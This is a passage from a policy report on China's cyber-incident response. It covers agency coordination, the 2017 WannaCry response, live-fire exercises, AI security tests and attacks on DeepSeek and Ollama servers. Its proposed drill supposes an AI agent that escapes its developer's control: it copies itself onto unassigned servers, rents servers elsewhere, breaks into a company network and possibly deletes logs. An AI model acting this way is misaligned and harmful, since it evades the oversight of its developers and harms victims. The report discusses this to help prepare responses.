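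They could also disagree about what to do first. MIIT might want the cloud company to shut down part of its platform until technicians have removed the malicious program. The central bank would want payments working again as soon as possible. The police would want the affected machines left alone until they had copied the evidence. These three bodies have the same rank, so none can overrule another.

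The central bank also has little direct power over the company that must fix the problem. Its incident rules apply only to institutions it has approved or recognised, and Clifford Chance notes that outside suppliers are bound mainly through their contracts with those institutions. The central bank would have to work through the payment company or ask MIIT to order the fix.

Such a dispute would go first to CAC's emergency office, which coordinates between ministries, but the 2017 plan does not clearly give it the power to impose a decision on them. A national command would have that power, but the central authorities form one only for an especially major incident, or "when necessary". With 12 million people affected, officials would have good grounds for one. With 8 million, the ministries would probably have to settle the matter among themselves or take it to the State Council. Grading an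 incident as especially major is therefore the surest way to get a single decision-maker, so officials have a reason to grade high when agencies disagree.

Which rules apply also depends on the cause, which may not be known for hours. If engineers found that a faulty software update had brought the platform down, the telecoms emergency plan would probably no longer apply, and the police would have no crime to investigate. The financial regulator's draft covers outages with a cybersecurity cause, so it might no longer apply to the banks either. The general measures would still apply, since they cover defects and faults. The companies would do best to report the outage as if it were an attack and correct the report later.

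### Where AI appears in the sector rules

None of these emergency plans appears to name AI as a cause or type of emergency. The industrial control guide does not mention AI, and the published triggers in the telecoms plan concern networks, leaks and viruses. The MPS's 2020 opinions list AI among the technologies that operators should use to defend themselves.

Finance has come closest. In June 2026 the financial regulator issued guiding opinions on AI in banking and insurance, with 32 measures on governance, development, data, computing power, risk management and other matters. They cover the AI that banks and insurers build or use themselves, and they are guidance, not an emergency plan. Some of the sector's binding rules already cover models. Banks must review a model's data security before using it, and the central bank requires institutions that use an outside model to keep their raw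 data under their own control.

The financial regulator's July draft might do more in an emergency, although its relevant clauses are not specific to AI. Banks would have to assess the security of any new technology before adopting it. They would also have to immediately report any flaw, supply chain risk or threat intelligence that could affect the industry. If a bank found that an AI agent it rented could be tricked into moving money, it would have to tell the regulator even if no customer had lost money, provided that officials accepted this as a flaw. If the agent's supplier were an important contractor, it would have to take part in the bank's yearly drill.

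These sector rules suit an AI failure that stays within one industry, because the regulator knows the systems and the companies know whom to call. They would work less well if banks, factories and carriers all used the same model and it malfunctioned everywhere at once. Each regulator would receive reports only from its own sector and could tell its companies to disconnect the model. But any order to the developer would have to come from an agency with authority over it, and none of these plans identifies one. MIIT's telecoms plan and industrial guide both date from 2017, so the ministry could address this in the current national round of plan revisions.

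## The response to the WannaCry worm in May 2017

The WannaCry ransomware worm reached China on Friday 12 May 2017, four months after CAC circulated the national plan to officials and six weeks before CAC published it. The Cybersecurity Law did not take effect until 1 June, so officials could not yet use its power to order "necessary measures", and MIIT's telecoms plan came later still. Officials had the unpublished plan, the 2009 telecoms rules and any working relationships they had built. WannaCry is still the best-documented test of the system, because CNCERT and several security companies recorded what they did and when.

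### How the worm spread

WannaCry encrypted the files on a computer and demanded $300 to $600 in bitcoin to unlock them. It spread through a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service, which accepts connections on port 445. The worm scanned for machines with that port open and installed itself without anyone clicking on anything. Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, told its customers that the criminals had adapted EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency attack tool that hackers had leaked in April. *In-Depth Analysis Report on WannaCry Ransomware* (2017), by Antiy, another Chinese security company, pointed out that Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw in March.

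Unpatched internal networks suffered most. Many organisations kept these networks separate from the internet and neglected to update them because they seemed safe. Guo Qiquan, chief engineer of the MPS's cybersecurity bureau, said in a Xinhua report of 16 May that some of them had unauthorised outside connections, and that staff used the same USB sticks on the internal networks and on computers connected to the internet. Once inside, the worm could spread easily among large numbers of vulnerable machines. University computers were exposed more directly, because they often had public internet addresses and no firewall blocking port 445.

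### From Friday afternoon to Tuesday

The worm tried to contact a long web address contained in its code. Researchers at the network company Cisco saw the first such request at 15:24 Beijing time on Friday, according to Wu Qingwei (吴清伟, 2017), a Cisco consultant. Scanning for vulnerable machines was climbing steeply by about 17:00. Antiy noticed a large outbreak at 20:00 and raised its internal alert to the highest level at 20:20.

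Antiy published its first analysis at 05:38 on Saturday, less than ten hours after it noticed the outbreak, and reported to the authorities the same day. According to Zhao (2018), CNCERT then coordinated Antiy, Qihoo 360 and other companies in analysing samples and building defence tools, and published an official announcement. Yan Hanbing, then deputy head of CNCERT's operations department, told the state television programme *Focus Interview* (焦点访谈) in September 2017 that CNCERT had detected more than a million attacks and nearly 10,000 infected machines by midday that Saturday. At 15:00 that day, Antiy began giving out warnings, protection manuals and patches.

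TechNode (2017) reported that on Sunday three Beijing city agencies (the cyberspace office, the police, and the economy and information technology commission) jointly warned of a variant that ignored the web address in the original code. At 15:00 CNCERT released its own manual. By then it had counted more than two million machines under attack and about 35,000 infected, fewer than 2% of them. Harbin Engineering University's *应对 Windows 操作系统勒索软件“WannaCry”处置手册*, which is based on CNCERT's manual, tells users to unplug an infected machine, copy any undamaged files to offline storage, and either reinstall Windows or run Antiy's removal tool. Qihoo 360's recovery tool might then restore some encrypted files. Users of healthy machines should disconnect, block port 445, reconnect and install the patch.

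Officials had worried about Monday, when thousands of offices would switch on computers that had been off all weekend. CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau urged people to update their security software. It said the police, the authorities for industry and information technology, education, banking and cyberspace, and some security companies had taken measures, according to Beijing Review's *Cyberspace Authority Warns of Ransomware Attack* (2017). The statement did not describe the measures, so it is hard to tell what MIIT did. Guo said the police were working with security companies to help important industries patch their systems, and were investigating the crime. Some carriers had already taken precautions, presumably by blocking port 445.

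According to CNCERT data in *Cyber sleuths* (Cui, 2017), an average of 213,000 computers an hour came under attack on Monday and Tuesday, down from 520,000 over the weekend. CNCERT said the worm was under control but warned that the risk remained high.

### The victims

PetroChina, the state oil company, suffered the most visible disruption. Around 20,000 of its petrol stations lost internet access, and customers could not pay by card or phone (He and Zhao, *30,000 Chinese organizations and government depts. hit by 'WannaCry'*, 2017). The company said the failure lasted about 12 hours (AFP, *China denies universities hit hard by ransomware*, 2017).

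Southwest University is the clearest case among universities. The worm paralysed its internal network and student payment cards, according to Caixin Global's *‘WannaCry’ Ransomware Hijacks China’s Schools, Government Agencies* (2017). Students elsewhere complained that they could not open their final theses. Wolf Street's *Hotbed of Bootleg Software, China Gets Hit Most by WannaCry* (2017), citing the New York Times, lists Tsinghua University, Hainan Airlines and some Bank of China cash machines among the victims. Tsinghua and Peking University announced that quick action had prevented "large-scale" infection, which does not rule out a smaller one.

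The worm also affected a social security department in Changsha, the exit-entry bureau in Dalian, a housing fund in Zhuhai and an industry regulator in Xuzhou, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Issues Cybersecurity Alert as Ransomware Attack Highlights Security Loopholes*. Some government bodies suspended services on Monday, including application processing and traffic enforcement.

That same weekend, defences were uneven within a single large company. China Telecom, a state carrier, told its employees to install a patch it had supplied itself. When that failed, it gave them one from Qihoo 360.

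### Competing counts

Nobody knows how many Chinese computers the worm infected, and the main counts measured different things. Among sources outside China, *WannaCry ransomware that infected Telefonica and NHS hospitals is spreading aggressively* (Křoustek, 2017) gave figures from the antivirus company Avast, and Carrier Management (2017) reported a worldwide total from Tom Bossert, the US president's homeland security adviser.

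| Source of the count | Date in May | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNCERT, on *Focus Interview* | 14 | About 35,000 | Infected machines in China |
| CNCERT, through Radio Free Asia | 15 | About 18,000 | Infected internet addresses in China |
| Qihoo 360, through TechNode | 14 | 29,372 | Affected organisations in China |
| China Education and Research Network, through AFP | 15 | 66 | Affected universities, out of 1,600 |
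| Avast, in Křoustek | 15 | Over 213,000 | Detections in 112 countries |
| Tom Bossert, through Carrier Management | 15 | 300,000 | Infected machines in 150 countries |

CNCERT's two figures are compatible, because several machines in an office often share one public address. Qihoo 360's figure is less clear, because Caixin Global described it as internet addresses under attack and Sixth Tone as individual computers. The count probably began with addresses, which analysts then matched to organisations.

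That would help explain the dispute over how many universities were affected. Qihoo 360 counted 4,341 educational institutions. The education network, which operates under the Ministry of Education, called such reports "malicious" hype and acknowledged only 66 affected universities. Neither number deserves much confidence. Qihoo 360's category included schools and research bodies, and it may have counted the same campus many times. Both sides also had an interest in the result, because Qihoo 360 sells antivirus software and the education network was defending its own record.

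Xinhua reported on 16 May that 39,730 institutions had been infected by Saturday evening, and state television reported about 40,000. Both figures are probably mistaken, because Xinhua gave the same number of infected educational institutions, 4,341, that other outlets described as about 15% of the total. That number is about 15% of 29,372 but only 11% of 39,730.

Comparing China with the rest of the world is even harder. CNCERT found that half of the infected addresses were in China by 14 May, according to Global Voices' *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry* (2017). If 18,000 addresses were half, the world total would have been only about 36,000, so CNCERT was probably counting only the infections that its own monitoring could detect. Avast named Russia, Ukraine and Taiwan as the main targets, but it detects attacks only on computers that run its software, and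 there may be few of those in mainland China. Nearly half of the attacks on clients of Network Box, a Hong Kong security company, came from China, which is some independent evidence that China had a large share of the infections.

CNCERT's count of 35,000 also shows a problem with grading incidents by the number of infected machines. WannaCry was not a botnet, but the botnet thresholds in the 2009 telecoms rules would have rated it only a general incident, even though drivers at thousands of petrol stations could not pay by card.

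### Whether officials activated the national plan

State television's *Focus Interview* programme said China's cybersecurity emergency plan "started quickly". It did not give a response level or a time, or say who made the decision.

Zhao's account seems more definite. Zhao writes that at 20:20 on Friday "the emergency response level was upgraded" to "extremely serious", which sounds like the top of the national scale. But Zhao does not identify whose level this was, and Antiy's *Emergency Response Service* reports that Antiy raised its own alert at the same minute. Antiy was one of the companies working with CNCERT that weekend, so CNCERT may have adopted Antiy's timeline. Alternatively, CNCERT may have raised an internal level.

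No source confirms that officials formally activated level I of the 2017 plan. Under that level, the central authorities should have formed a national command, but neither CAC's statement of 15 May nor the television programme mentions one being formed. The programme said only that the authorities could set up a command "when necessary", and it presented the publication of the plan in June as the step that put emergency response on an institutional footing. That wording would be odd if a command had run the response in May. Most likely, CAC's emergency office coordinated the ministries under the plan at a lower level, or without declaring a level.

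WannaCry may also not have met the criteria for level I, since most affected organisations kept working, though slowly. Nobody could have known on Friday evening that they would.

### What stopped the worm

Microsoft had released the patch two months before the attack, and on 12 May it released another for old versions of Windows that it no longer supported. Zhang Shuai, a CNCERT engineer, attributed the drop in attacks mainly to users installing these patches. That explanation is probably incomplete, because a patch protects a computer from infection but does not stop other machines from attacking it. The number of computers under attack falls only when fewer infected machines are scanning for targets.

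A researcher in Britain had a more direct effect on the scanning by taking control of an unregistered web address in the worm's code. The worm stopped if that address answered. In Huanqiu, Xing Yutong (邢雨桐, 2017) dated the resulting relief to Saturday evening in China. By then, *Global Cyber Attack Slows But Experts See Risk of Fresh Strikes* (2017), a Reuters report in Fortune, already described the attack as apparently dying down. The attack had slowed worldwide by Monday, including in countries where Chinese officials had no influence, which suggests that China's own measures explain only part of the decline.

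The off switch did not work on isolated networks, which mattered a great deal in China. Computers on these networks could not reach the outside address, so the worm kept encrypting their files. Organisations that had separated their networks for safety got the least help from the discovery, and someone had to protect their machines by hand.

Coordination probably contributed most by helping people and organizations protect their computers. CNCERT's manual gave everyone the same instructions and combined tools from two competing companies. The police brought security experts to important industries, and the news media told people what to do before they returned to work. Qihoo 360 concluded on Monday that the feared wide-scale infection of institutions had not happened. No one can say how many infections the authorities prevented, because the outbreak fell on a weekend and many machines were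 switched off anyway.

The official response was fairly slow. CNCERT published its manual 43 hours after Antiy noticed the outbreak and a full day after Antiy began distributing its own. An organisation that waited for CNCERT's detailed instructions would have waited through the worst of the attack, although the most urgent advice, to unplug the machine, needed little analysis.

State television reported that the joint effort had effectively stopped the attack on 15 May, while CNCERT was still recording more than 200,000 targets an hour. WannaCry infections continued for years after the emergency. CNCERT's weekly ransomware reports counted 3,291 infections at Chinese organisations in one week of February 2022 and 2,009 in a week of December 2022. The worm could no longer encrypt machines connected to the internet, but CNCERT took the figures as evidence that many computers still lacked basic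 protection.

### The lessons officials drew

CNCERT held its annual conference in Qingdao ten days after the outbreak. Its deputy director, Liu Xinran, stressed that the worm had no specific target and that any Windows user could be a victim (Cui and Xie, 2017, *WannaCry hackings expose weaknesses*). Senior officials at the conference wanted China to be able to handle similar and even worse attacks. Guo, at the MPS, emphasised watching for new variants, issuing early warnings, and acting on them quickly.

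Guo's most technically useful remarks were about internal networks. Officials had treated isolation as protection, but WannaCry showed that an isolated network without updates could be more dangerous than a connected one. Xiao Xinguang of Antiy made the same point on television, adding that unhardened machines and poor security awareness among staff let a threat spread through the whole network.

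Officials said much less publicly about pirated software, and they did not explain why so many organisations had ignored a patch for two months. AFP suggested that the government's reticence might reflect the prevalence of pirated software in China, although there was no evidence at the time of how much piracy had helped the worm. In December, *Industry body underlines emergency response mechanism* (Ouyang, 2017) reported that the deputy secretary-general of the Cybersecurity Association of China was still warning about the risks.

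WannaCry came too late to shape the text of the national plan, but it may have encouraged CAC to publish it. Xinhua's report on the plan's publication, carried by Beijing Review (2017), mentioned the worm's attack on petrol stations and colleges.

The case also provides a practical test for AI emergencies, which is whether outsiders can see the harm on the network and already have a fix to distribute. WannaCry met both conditions, since its scans of port 445 were easy to count and the patch was free. Anyone with an infected machine also had a copy of the worm, so a private company could publish an analysis overnight and a researcher in another country could find the kill switch.

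An AI agent that used a known software flaw to break into thousands of organisations would pass too, and the response to WannaCry over the weekend of 12 May would be a reasonable guide to handling it. A released model that helped someone make a weapon would fail both parts. A developer losing control of a model in its own data centre would fail the first part, even if shutting down the machines would solve the problem. Unlike Antiy in 2017, outside experts would have no sample to examine until the developer gave them access.

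## National live-fire exercises and what an AI drill would need

During WannaCry, officials learned which organisations had neglected their internal networks only when the worm got in. China also looks for such weaknesses on purpose. Each year the MPS leads live-fire exercises called 护网 ("protect the network"), in which teams of hackers attack working networks while the networks' own staff defend them. These exercises are the obvious starting point for an AI drill, but they test technicians much more than they test the officials who would have to make the hard decisions.

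### What is official and what comes from security firms

Official documents confirm that the exercises take place and that the police lead them. The MPS's 2020 opinions require critical infrastructure operators to take part by defending their networks. *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs* (Talbert, 2026) describes a yearly MPS programme, "Clean Net/Protect the Net", as the framework for the national exercises. At its 2025 meeting, the ministry told police to step up security testing of key systems. The exercises usually take place in July and August, but the dates shift when international politics require it, according to the industry websites Talbert relies on.

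Nearly everything else comes from companies that earn money from the exercises. The most detailed account is a handbook for organisers that the security company QiAnXin (奇安信) published in August 2019. QiAnXin had helped to organise 56 exercises in the previous 18 months, for ministries, provinces, police forces, banks and others. Its advice covers exercises of every size, so the rules of the national one may differ.

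According to the handbook, only a few organisations took part in the national exercise in 2016, and more than a hundred in 2019. The handbook calls 2016 the starting stage, which supports the usual claim that the exercises began that year but does not rule out earlier trials. The MPS does not appear to publish its own figures.

The attacks also became harder to stop. In 2016 attackers mostly tried the points where a network meets the internet. In 2017 they found that once they had broken through the outer defences, they could move around inside quite easily. Defenders then got better at spotting and tracing intruders, so in 2018 attackers began going through suppliers. By 2019 they were using unpublished software flaws, false identities and fake Wi-Fi networks.

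### How an exercise runs

QiAnXin recommends that an exercise last one to two weeks, usually during office hours, although organisers can run it around the clock. Security companies supply most of the attack teams, each with three to five people. The target organisation's own staff defend it, often with hired help. A command group of senior officials and technical experts oversees both sides, and a separate panel of judges awards points.

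Before the exercise starts, the defenders back up their systems and the organisers give the attackers written authorisation. The attackers work on computers that record their screens, and the organisers record all their network traffic. The rules limit which systems the attackers may target but not the route they take, so a team that cannot get into a bank directly may try the bank's software supplier. Teams submit screenshots to prove which systems they have reached.

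Attackers may not do any of the following:

- flood a system with traffic, unless the organisers have authorised it;
- bribe the defenders;
- break into buildings, tap outside cables or use radio jammers;
- use worms, or any program that spreads by itself, deletes files or crashes servers;
- change a web page without the command group's approval, and then only to post a picture that the group supplies.

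If a system fails, the defenders tell the command group, which orders the attackers to stop immediately. These limits are sensible when the target may be a working hospital, but they prevent participants from rehearsing another WannaCry in a live-fire exercise, because the rules ban the features that made it dangerous.

### Points, prizes and budgets

Attackers gain points for reaching the target system, for taking over systems that control many others, and for obtaining accounts. They lose points for breaking the rules. Defenders gain points for detecting an attack, removing the intruder, handling the emergency, tracing the attacker and writing a good final report. Organisers can add points for striking back. The handbook mentions deductions for defenders but does not list them, and it gives no point values.

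Both sides are ranked, and the best teams get trophies and certificates. The organisers then send each defending organisation an analysis of what went wrong, and it must fix the problems and report back. Across its 56 exercises, QiAnXin counted more than 2,300 important systems and servers that attackers could have taken over. As a vendor, QiAnXin has reasons to report a large number, but the average of about 40 per exercise is believable.

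Shanghai's city-level drill for its industrial and information sector also gives prizes. Thirty attack teams took part in one round, and the city named the company behind the shopping app POIZON an "Outstanding Blue Team", according to BestHub's *What Shanghai's "Panshi Action" Cyber Drill Reveals About Industry Security*. "Blue" probably means the defenders here, although Talbert notes that Chinese agencies and large firms often reverse the Western meanings of red and blue.

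The effect of a bad result on anyone's career is much harder to establish. The 2020 opinions make the head of each organisation responsible for its critical infrastructure, so a poor ranking would embarrass an identifiable person. No public rule seems to tie promotion or dismissal to the score.

There is better evidence that the exercises affect spending, though it does not show that results drive budgets. In April 2024 the Guangdong subsidiary of one of China's two grid companies set aside about $175,000 of a $6.5 million cybersecurity purchase for technical support in attack and defence. The other company, State Grid, has paid for its attacking and defending teams under separate budget lines (Talbert). *What Is China's "Huwang" Cybersecurity Exercise*, from the training business MaGe Linux Operations, advertises daily pay of 1,500 to 3,000 yuan (about $225 to $450) for individuals, but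 the business is recruiting students and may be quoting the better jobs.

### Weaknesses of the exercises

Defenders know when the attack is coming, because the organisers hold a launch meeting, announce the dates and check that everyone has made backups. An organisation can hire extra staff for two weeks and let them go afterwards, so its score may be a poor measure of its normal readiness. Advance notice can be defended as a way to encourage preparation, since a software flaw fixed before the exercise stays fixed, but this argument is much weaker for staffing.

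An organisation can also protect its score by taking exposed systems offline until the exercise is over, though how often this happens is unknown. The organisers could deduct points for failing to keep the service running, and they would probably have to, because otherwise going offline would be the safest defence. Long exercises also help, since few organisations can keep an important service switched off for two weeks.

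Another worry is what the attackers learn. Talbert argues that the grid companies' teams add to China's ability to attack foreign power grids, partly because researchers at a subsidiary generated test attacks on Modbus, a control protocol common in Western grids. The Modbus evidence is thin, since factories and utilities all over the world use the protocol and a Chinese company has good reason to test it. Benincasa (2025) makes a stronger case in *Simulation Meets Reality*, finding that three Chinese companies that the United States had indicted or sanctioned over hacking also ran live-fire training for security staff.

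This matters for AI because a developer would have to let outsiders examine its model. Chinese rules require makers of network products to report flaws in them to MIIT within two days. They also forbid anyone to share unpublished flaws with organisations or individuals abroad, other than the product's maker. Talbert argues that the state security ministry also gains access to reported flaws. A developer might therefore reasonably ask who would keep a list of ways to make its model misbehave.

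### The 2026 tests that involve AI

CNCERT announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative on 18 May 2026 under the guidance of CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). Some months later, the Azerbaijani news outlet Zerkalo reported on national trials in China with 251 teams from 151 organisations. The teams looked for software flaws, detected attacks, analysed security logs and identified suspicious activity by AI agents.

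These are probably the same programme. Both are national, both concern AI in cybersecurity, and an announcement in May would leave time for trials by the autumn. But Zerkalo does not name the organiser, so the link remains a guess. Its figures are also hard to check, because no known Chinese account gives the same numbers.

Zerkalo does not explain how the judges scored the teams, but an earlier set of tests gives some idea. In May 2025 an unnamed organiser circulated a description of seven test scenarios (测试场景说明), which may belong to a previous round. In one, an AI agent had to read emails, computer logs and address lookups, work out which suspicious events belonged to the same attack, and propose a response. In another, the AI had to pick out the successful attacks from a set of security alerts. Others involved credit card fraud, weaknesses in systems that track vehicles and ships, and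 unsafe text from a language model. The judges in these tests mostly measured accuracy and the share of real cases that the AI missed.

Such tests show whether AI can help a defender, which is useful to know before an emergency, but they have limited relevance to an emergency caused by an AI system. Each scenario has an answer key, so the organisers know which alerts are real. If a developer's model started behaving strangely, nobody would know which alerts were real, and the urgent question would be who should do what in the meantime. Of the tasks that Zerkalo lists, only detecting suspicious agents resembles this situation.

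Two other programmes are easy to confuse with the trials, and neither rehearses an emergency. The magazine 中国网信杂志 reported that a contest in Hong Kong attracted 290 teams, 40 of which reached the final on 23 August 2026. According to Media OutReach Newswire's *Hong Kong hosts 40 teams for AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026), teams of up to three people built AI agents that found and exploited flaws automatically. MIIT's research academy, CAICT, runs its own AI safety assessments, for which companies can register (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

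### A drill for an AI emergency

The technical part of an AI drill should run on a cyber range, a closed copy of a network, where a harmless scripted program can play the model. Organisers of live-fire exercises can let human hackers attack a real bank because they can tell the hackers to stop. They should not give a real model the same access when the drill's scenario is that nobody can stop it.

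CSET's *Downrange* examined five of 19 Chinese cyber ranges, chosen for their ties to the military or security services, and found that a yearly competition in Chengdu tries to copy Locked Shields, NATO's cyber defence exercise. In Locked Shields, the defenders protect the networks of an invented country, called Berylia in the 2016 edition (Defense Daily (2016)). Even if an AI drill uses a fictional scenario, its phone calls, report forms and orders should go through the real channels to the real people, with the word "exercise" on every message, because the drill is mainly testing those channels.

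An AI drill's scenario should begin with one small, ambiguous sign and spread to other sectors. Cyber exercises elsewhere already include knock-on effects. Singapore's 2025 exercise used AI-designed attack paths that disrupted 5G, power and rail testbeds, according to SUTD's *Cyber-Defence Exercise Incorporates Real Combat Intelligence for Realistic Training*. An American exercise in 2016 opened with more than a million homes and businesses without electricity and an oil spill off Texas and Louisiana (U.S. Department of War's *Cyber Guard 2016 Seeks to Manage Complexity in Invisible Domain*).

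Suppose that a developer is testing an AI agent on rented servers. The agent has copied itself onto machines that nobody assigned to it, and from one of them it has entered a logistics company's network. Only the control team, which runs the drill, knows this. The players are:

- the developer, including an executive who can order the model's shutdown;
- the cloud host that rents out the servers;
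- the logistics company, as the victim;
- CNCERT's analysts and the provincial cyberspace office;
- CAC's emergency office, the police and MIIT;
- a senior official with the authority to overrule the ministries.

The control team then feeds in events, starting in this drill at 20:00 on a Friday, the time Antiy noticed WannaCry. The time limits below are suggestions, and a first run would show how long people really take.

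| Time | Event | Decision to time | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | The developer's monitoring shows the agent on 40 servers that nobody assigned to it | Developer: stop the test or keep watching | The executive decides within 30 minutes and records why |
| 20:40 | The same account starts renting servers in another province | Cloud host: freeze the account or ask first | Host and developer speak within 20 minutes, and the host saves the logs before freezing anything |
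| 21:30 | The logistics company finds an intruder who used a stolen password | Victim: whom to tell. CNCERT: whether the two events are connected | CNCERT makes the connection within an hour |
| 22:30 | One engineer calls the extra servers a routine backup; another finds that somebody has deleted logs | Province and emergency office: which grade to give | A provisional grade within 30 minutes, with written reasons |
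| 23:30 | The host warns that cutting off the servers will also stop appointment systems at 30 hospitals | Senior official: cut off, isolate part of the system, or wait | One named person decides within 30 minutes, and the hospitals hear before anything stops |
| 02:00 | The developer reports that every copy is gone | Emergency office: end the response or continue | Somebody outside the company checks first |

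The timetable reveals a problem with the reporting rules even before the drill starts. Under the 2025 reporting measures, an ordinary developer has four hours to report, if it accepts that it has an incident at all. It could legally wait until midnight, after five of the six events. The province could then take until 01:00 to inform CAC. The logistics company might have no duty to report, because one intruder in its network may not count as a relatively major incident. CNCERT can pass the 21:30 test only if somebody volunteers information that the rules do not yet require.

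The organisers should also run a version in which the engineer is right that the extra servers are a backup. Otherwise players will learn to always switch everything off. In a real incident, if an official shuts down 30 hospitals' appointment systems over a backup job, people may ignore the official's next order. In both versions, the judges should assess each decision on what the player knew at the time.

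An AI drill can borrow several practices directly from the live-fire exercises, including written authorisation, backups, a record of what was done, a way to stop immediately, and the rule that participants must correct what they got wrong. The date should not be known in advance, so the organisers could announce a three-month window and start on any evening within it, as long as the hospitals and other bystanders are only simulated.

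Choosing an organiser and participants would be awkward. CAC has the legal duty to organise drills, but the drill would also test its own emergency office and the police. A university or research institute could run the control team and keep the scores, but it would need people who understand AI models, who are scarce. 谭 (2026), in *《网络安全人才实战能力报告—AI赋能篇》发布*, reported for Xinhua that many organisations leave the security of their models to conventional security teams or to developers, and that specialists usually have only a few years' experience. The best-qualified judges may well work for the developer or one of its competitors.

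### Rehearsing the decisions of senior officials

In QiAnXin's scheme, senior officials belong to the command group. They sit in a hall where they can follow the scores and give guidance at any time, and they can also stop the exercise. But the judges score only the attackers and defenders, so an official can attend every year without ever having to choose between two bad options with poor information.

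The 23:30 event is meant to force that choice. As in the payments failure, the police and MIIT would probably disagree about disconnecting the servers, and the health authorities would want the appointment systems to stay up. The developer would know the most but also have the strongest reason to downplay the danger. No expert could tell the official whether more copies of the agent existed. If the official waits an hour for a better answer, the judges should record that as a decision.

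Before the official decides, the judges could ask them to write down how likely it is that the developer has lost control, what evidence would change that estimate, and who will carry out the order. Afterwards, the judges could compare these notes with what the control team knew. One evening cannot show whether an official has good judgement, but several drills could reveal a habit of waiting too long or asking for certainty that nobody can provide.

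An AI drill would first need someone to play the national commander. The 2017 plan does not name the head of a national command, so the organisers would have to ask the Party's cybersecurity leadership for a name, and getting one would be useful even if the drill went badly. The commander should take part personally, because sending a deputy would deprive the commander of practice in running an AI emergency.

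Officials have an understandable reason to avoid such a test, since a written record of hesitation could be held against them for years. The judges could keep notes on individuals confidential and publish only the faults in the procedure, such as a telephone number that nobody answered. That would protect officials who perform badly as well as those who were unlucky, but it is probably worthwhile if it leads officials to take part honestly. The rankings and trophies in the live-fire exercises instead encourage defenders to look good.

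A cyber range would add little to a drill about a released model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A tabletop exercise would be more useful, with the developer, the police and the National Health Commission each holding part of the evidence. The developer might have an account's conversation logs, the police a suspicious purchase, and a hospital two patients with an unusual infection. The organizers would time how long the players take to connect the three, since none of the exercises or AI tests so far seems to have involved a security team talking to a doctor.

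## Warnings about AI tools and attacks on AI services

Chinese agencies do not seem to have rehearsed an AI emergency yet, but some have issued public warnings about AI. The warnings followed attacks on a Chinese AI service in January 2025. By September 2026, officials were talking openly about models whose developers had failed to contain them.

AI is the target of an incident if somebody attacks an AI service, steals a model or breaks into the server that runs it. It is the tool if a person uses it to break into networks or deceive people. It is the source if a model or agent causes harm that nobody asked for. Responders need to know which case applies, because the person who can stop the harm may be the operator of the service, the user of the tool or the developer of the model. The victim often cannot tell, because an intrusion by an AI agent may look the same whether a criminal ordered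 it or the agent went beyond its task.

### The attacks on DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek suddenly became famous for a capable and cheap AI model. On 27 January it said it was temporarily limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", according to The Hacker News' *Top-Rated Chinese AI App DeepSeek Limits Registrations Amid Cyberattacks* (2025). Existing users could still log in. The disruption lasted several days, and DeepSeek did not identify the attackers or describe the attacks, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*.

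Security companies supplied most of the public detail about the attacks on DeepSeek. XLab, a laboratory of QiAnXin, said the attacks had begun in early January and had since grown in scale and complexity, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025), published on 29 January. A day later, XLab reported that at least two botnets had joined the attacks and that attack commands had risen more than a hundredfold since Tuesday, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). NSFocus found three waves of attacks, on 25, 26 and 27 January, but it counted only those on a single internet address, so its findings do not contradict XLab's earlier starting date.

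These were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic so that ordinary users cannot get through. Chinese state media said the attacks came from the United States, a claim repeated in the headline of The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US* (2025). The source IP addresses are weak evidence for this, because the owners of devices in a botnet usually know nothing about the attack.

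In an interview on 环球网, Xiao Xinguang of Antiy explained that both botnets descended from Mirai, a program whose code leaked in 2016, and that so many gangs had reused the code that it was hard to trace who was behind them. He still attributed one to criminals with an American cultural background and the other to a group hostile to China, based on samples of the programs, including text in one that seemed to him designed to frame China. Attackers can plant such clues, as he had implied, so his second conclusion is much less secure than his first.

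CNCERT does not appear to have warned the public about the attacks on DeepSeek. Users could have done little in response, and DeepSeek asked people who could not register to wait and try again. The attacks would probably not have counted as major under the 2009 telecoms rules, because a newly popular chatbot was hardly a nationally important system. Today DeepSeek would have to report such attacks if they caused it direct losses of more than 5 million yuan.

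Criminals also used DeepSeek's name to spread malware. In April 2025 a national virus-analysis platform found a fake DeepSeek app that stole data from Android phones and could help fraudsters. The IT centre of Xi'an Jiaotong University (西安交通大学网络信息中心) passed the finding on as a "high-risk warning" in *DeepSeek”仿冒 AI 工具传播木马病毒紧急风险通告* (2025). It also warned of fake DeepSeek programs for Windows and Mac, which users could recognise as fake because DeepSeek had not released any programs for those systems. The incident involved AI only as a brand, and the ordinary procedures for malicious software were enough to handle it.

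### Exposed Ollama servers

DeepSeek's success set off a rush among government departments and state-owned companies to run AI models on their own machines, often with a free program called Ollama. In its February 2025 magazine, QiAnXin (奇安信, 2025) reported that 88.9% of privately installed models were open to anyone on the internet without a password. Strangers could use them, interrupt the service or delete the model. QiAnXin sells protection against such problems. The true share was most likely lower, because its mapping tool looks for machines visible from the internet and probably missed models behind a proper firewall.

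CNCERT's vulnerability database lists the Ollama vulnerability as CNVD-2025-04094. NSFOCUS described it on 13 March 2025 in *Ollama Unauthorized Access Vulnerability Due to Improper Configuration (CNVD-2025-04094)* (2025). Ollama did not check who was connecting unless the server's owner added an access control, so an outsider could steal the model, feed it false information, change its settings or use its computing power. Attackers were already exploiting this. Owners could protect their servers by taking them off the public internet or putting an access control in front of them.

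The database suited this case because the weakness was in ordinary software around the model. But a database entry does not help owners who never read it. In May 2026 researchers warned that a new flaw threatened more than 300,000 Ollama servers that were still exposed, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). That figure is worldwide, so it does not show how many Chinese owners had followed the advice.

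### OpenClaw

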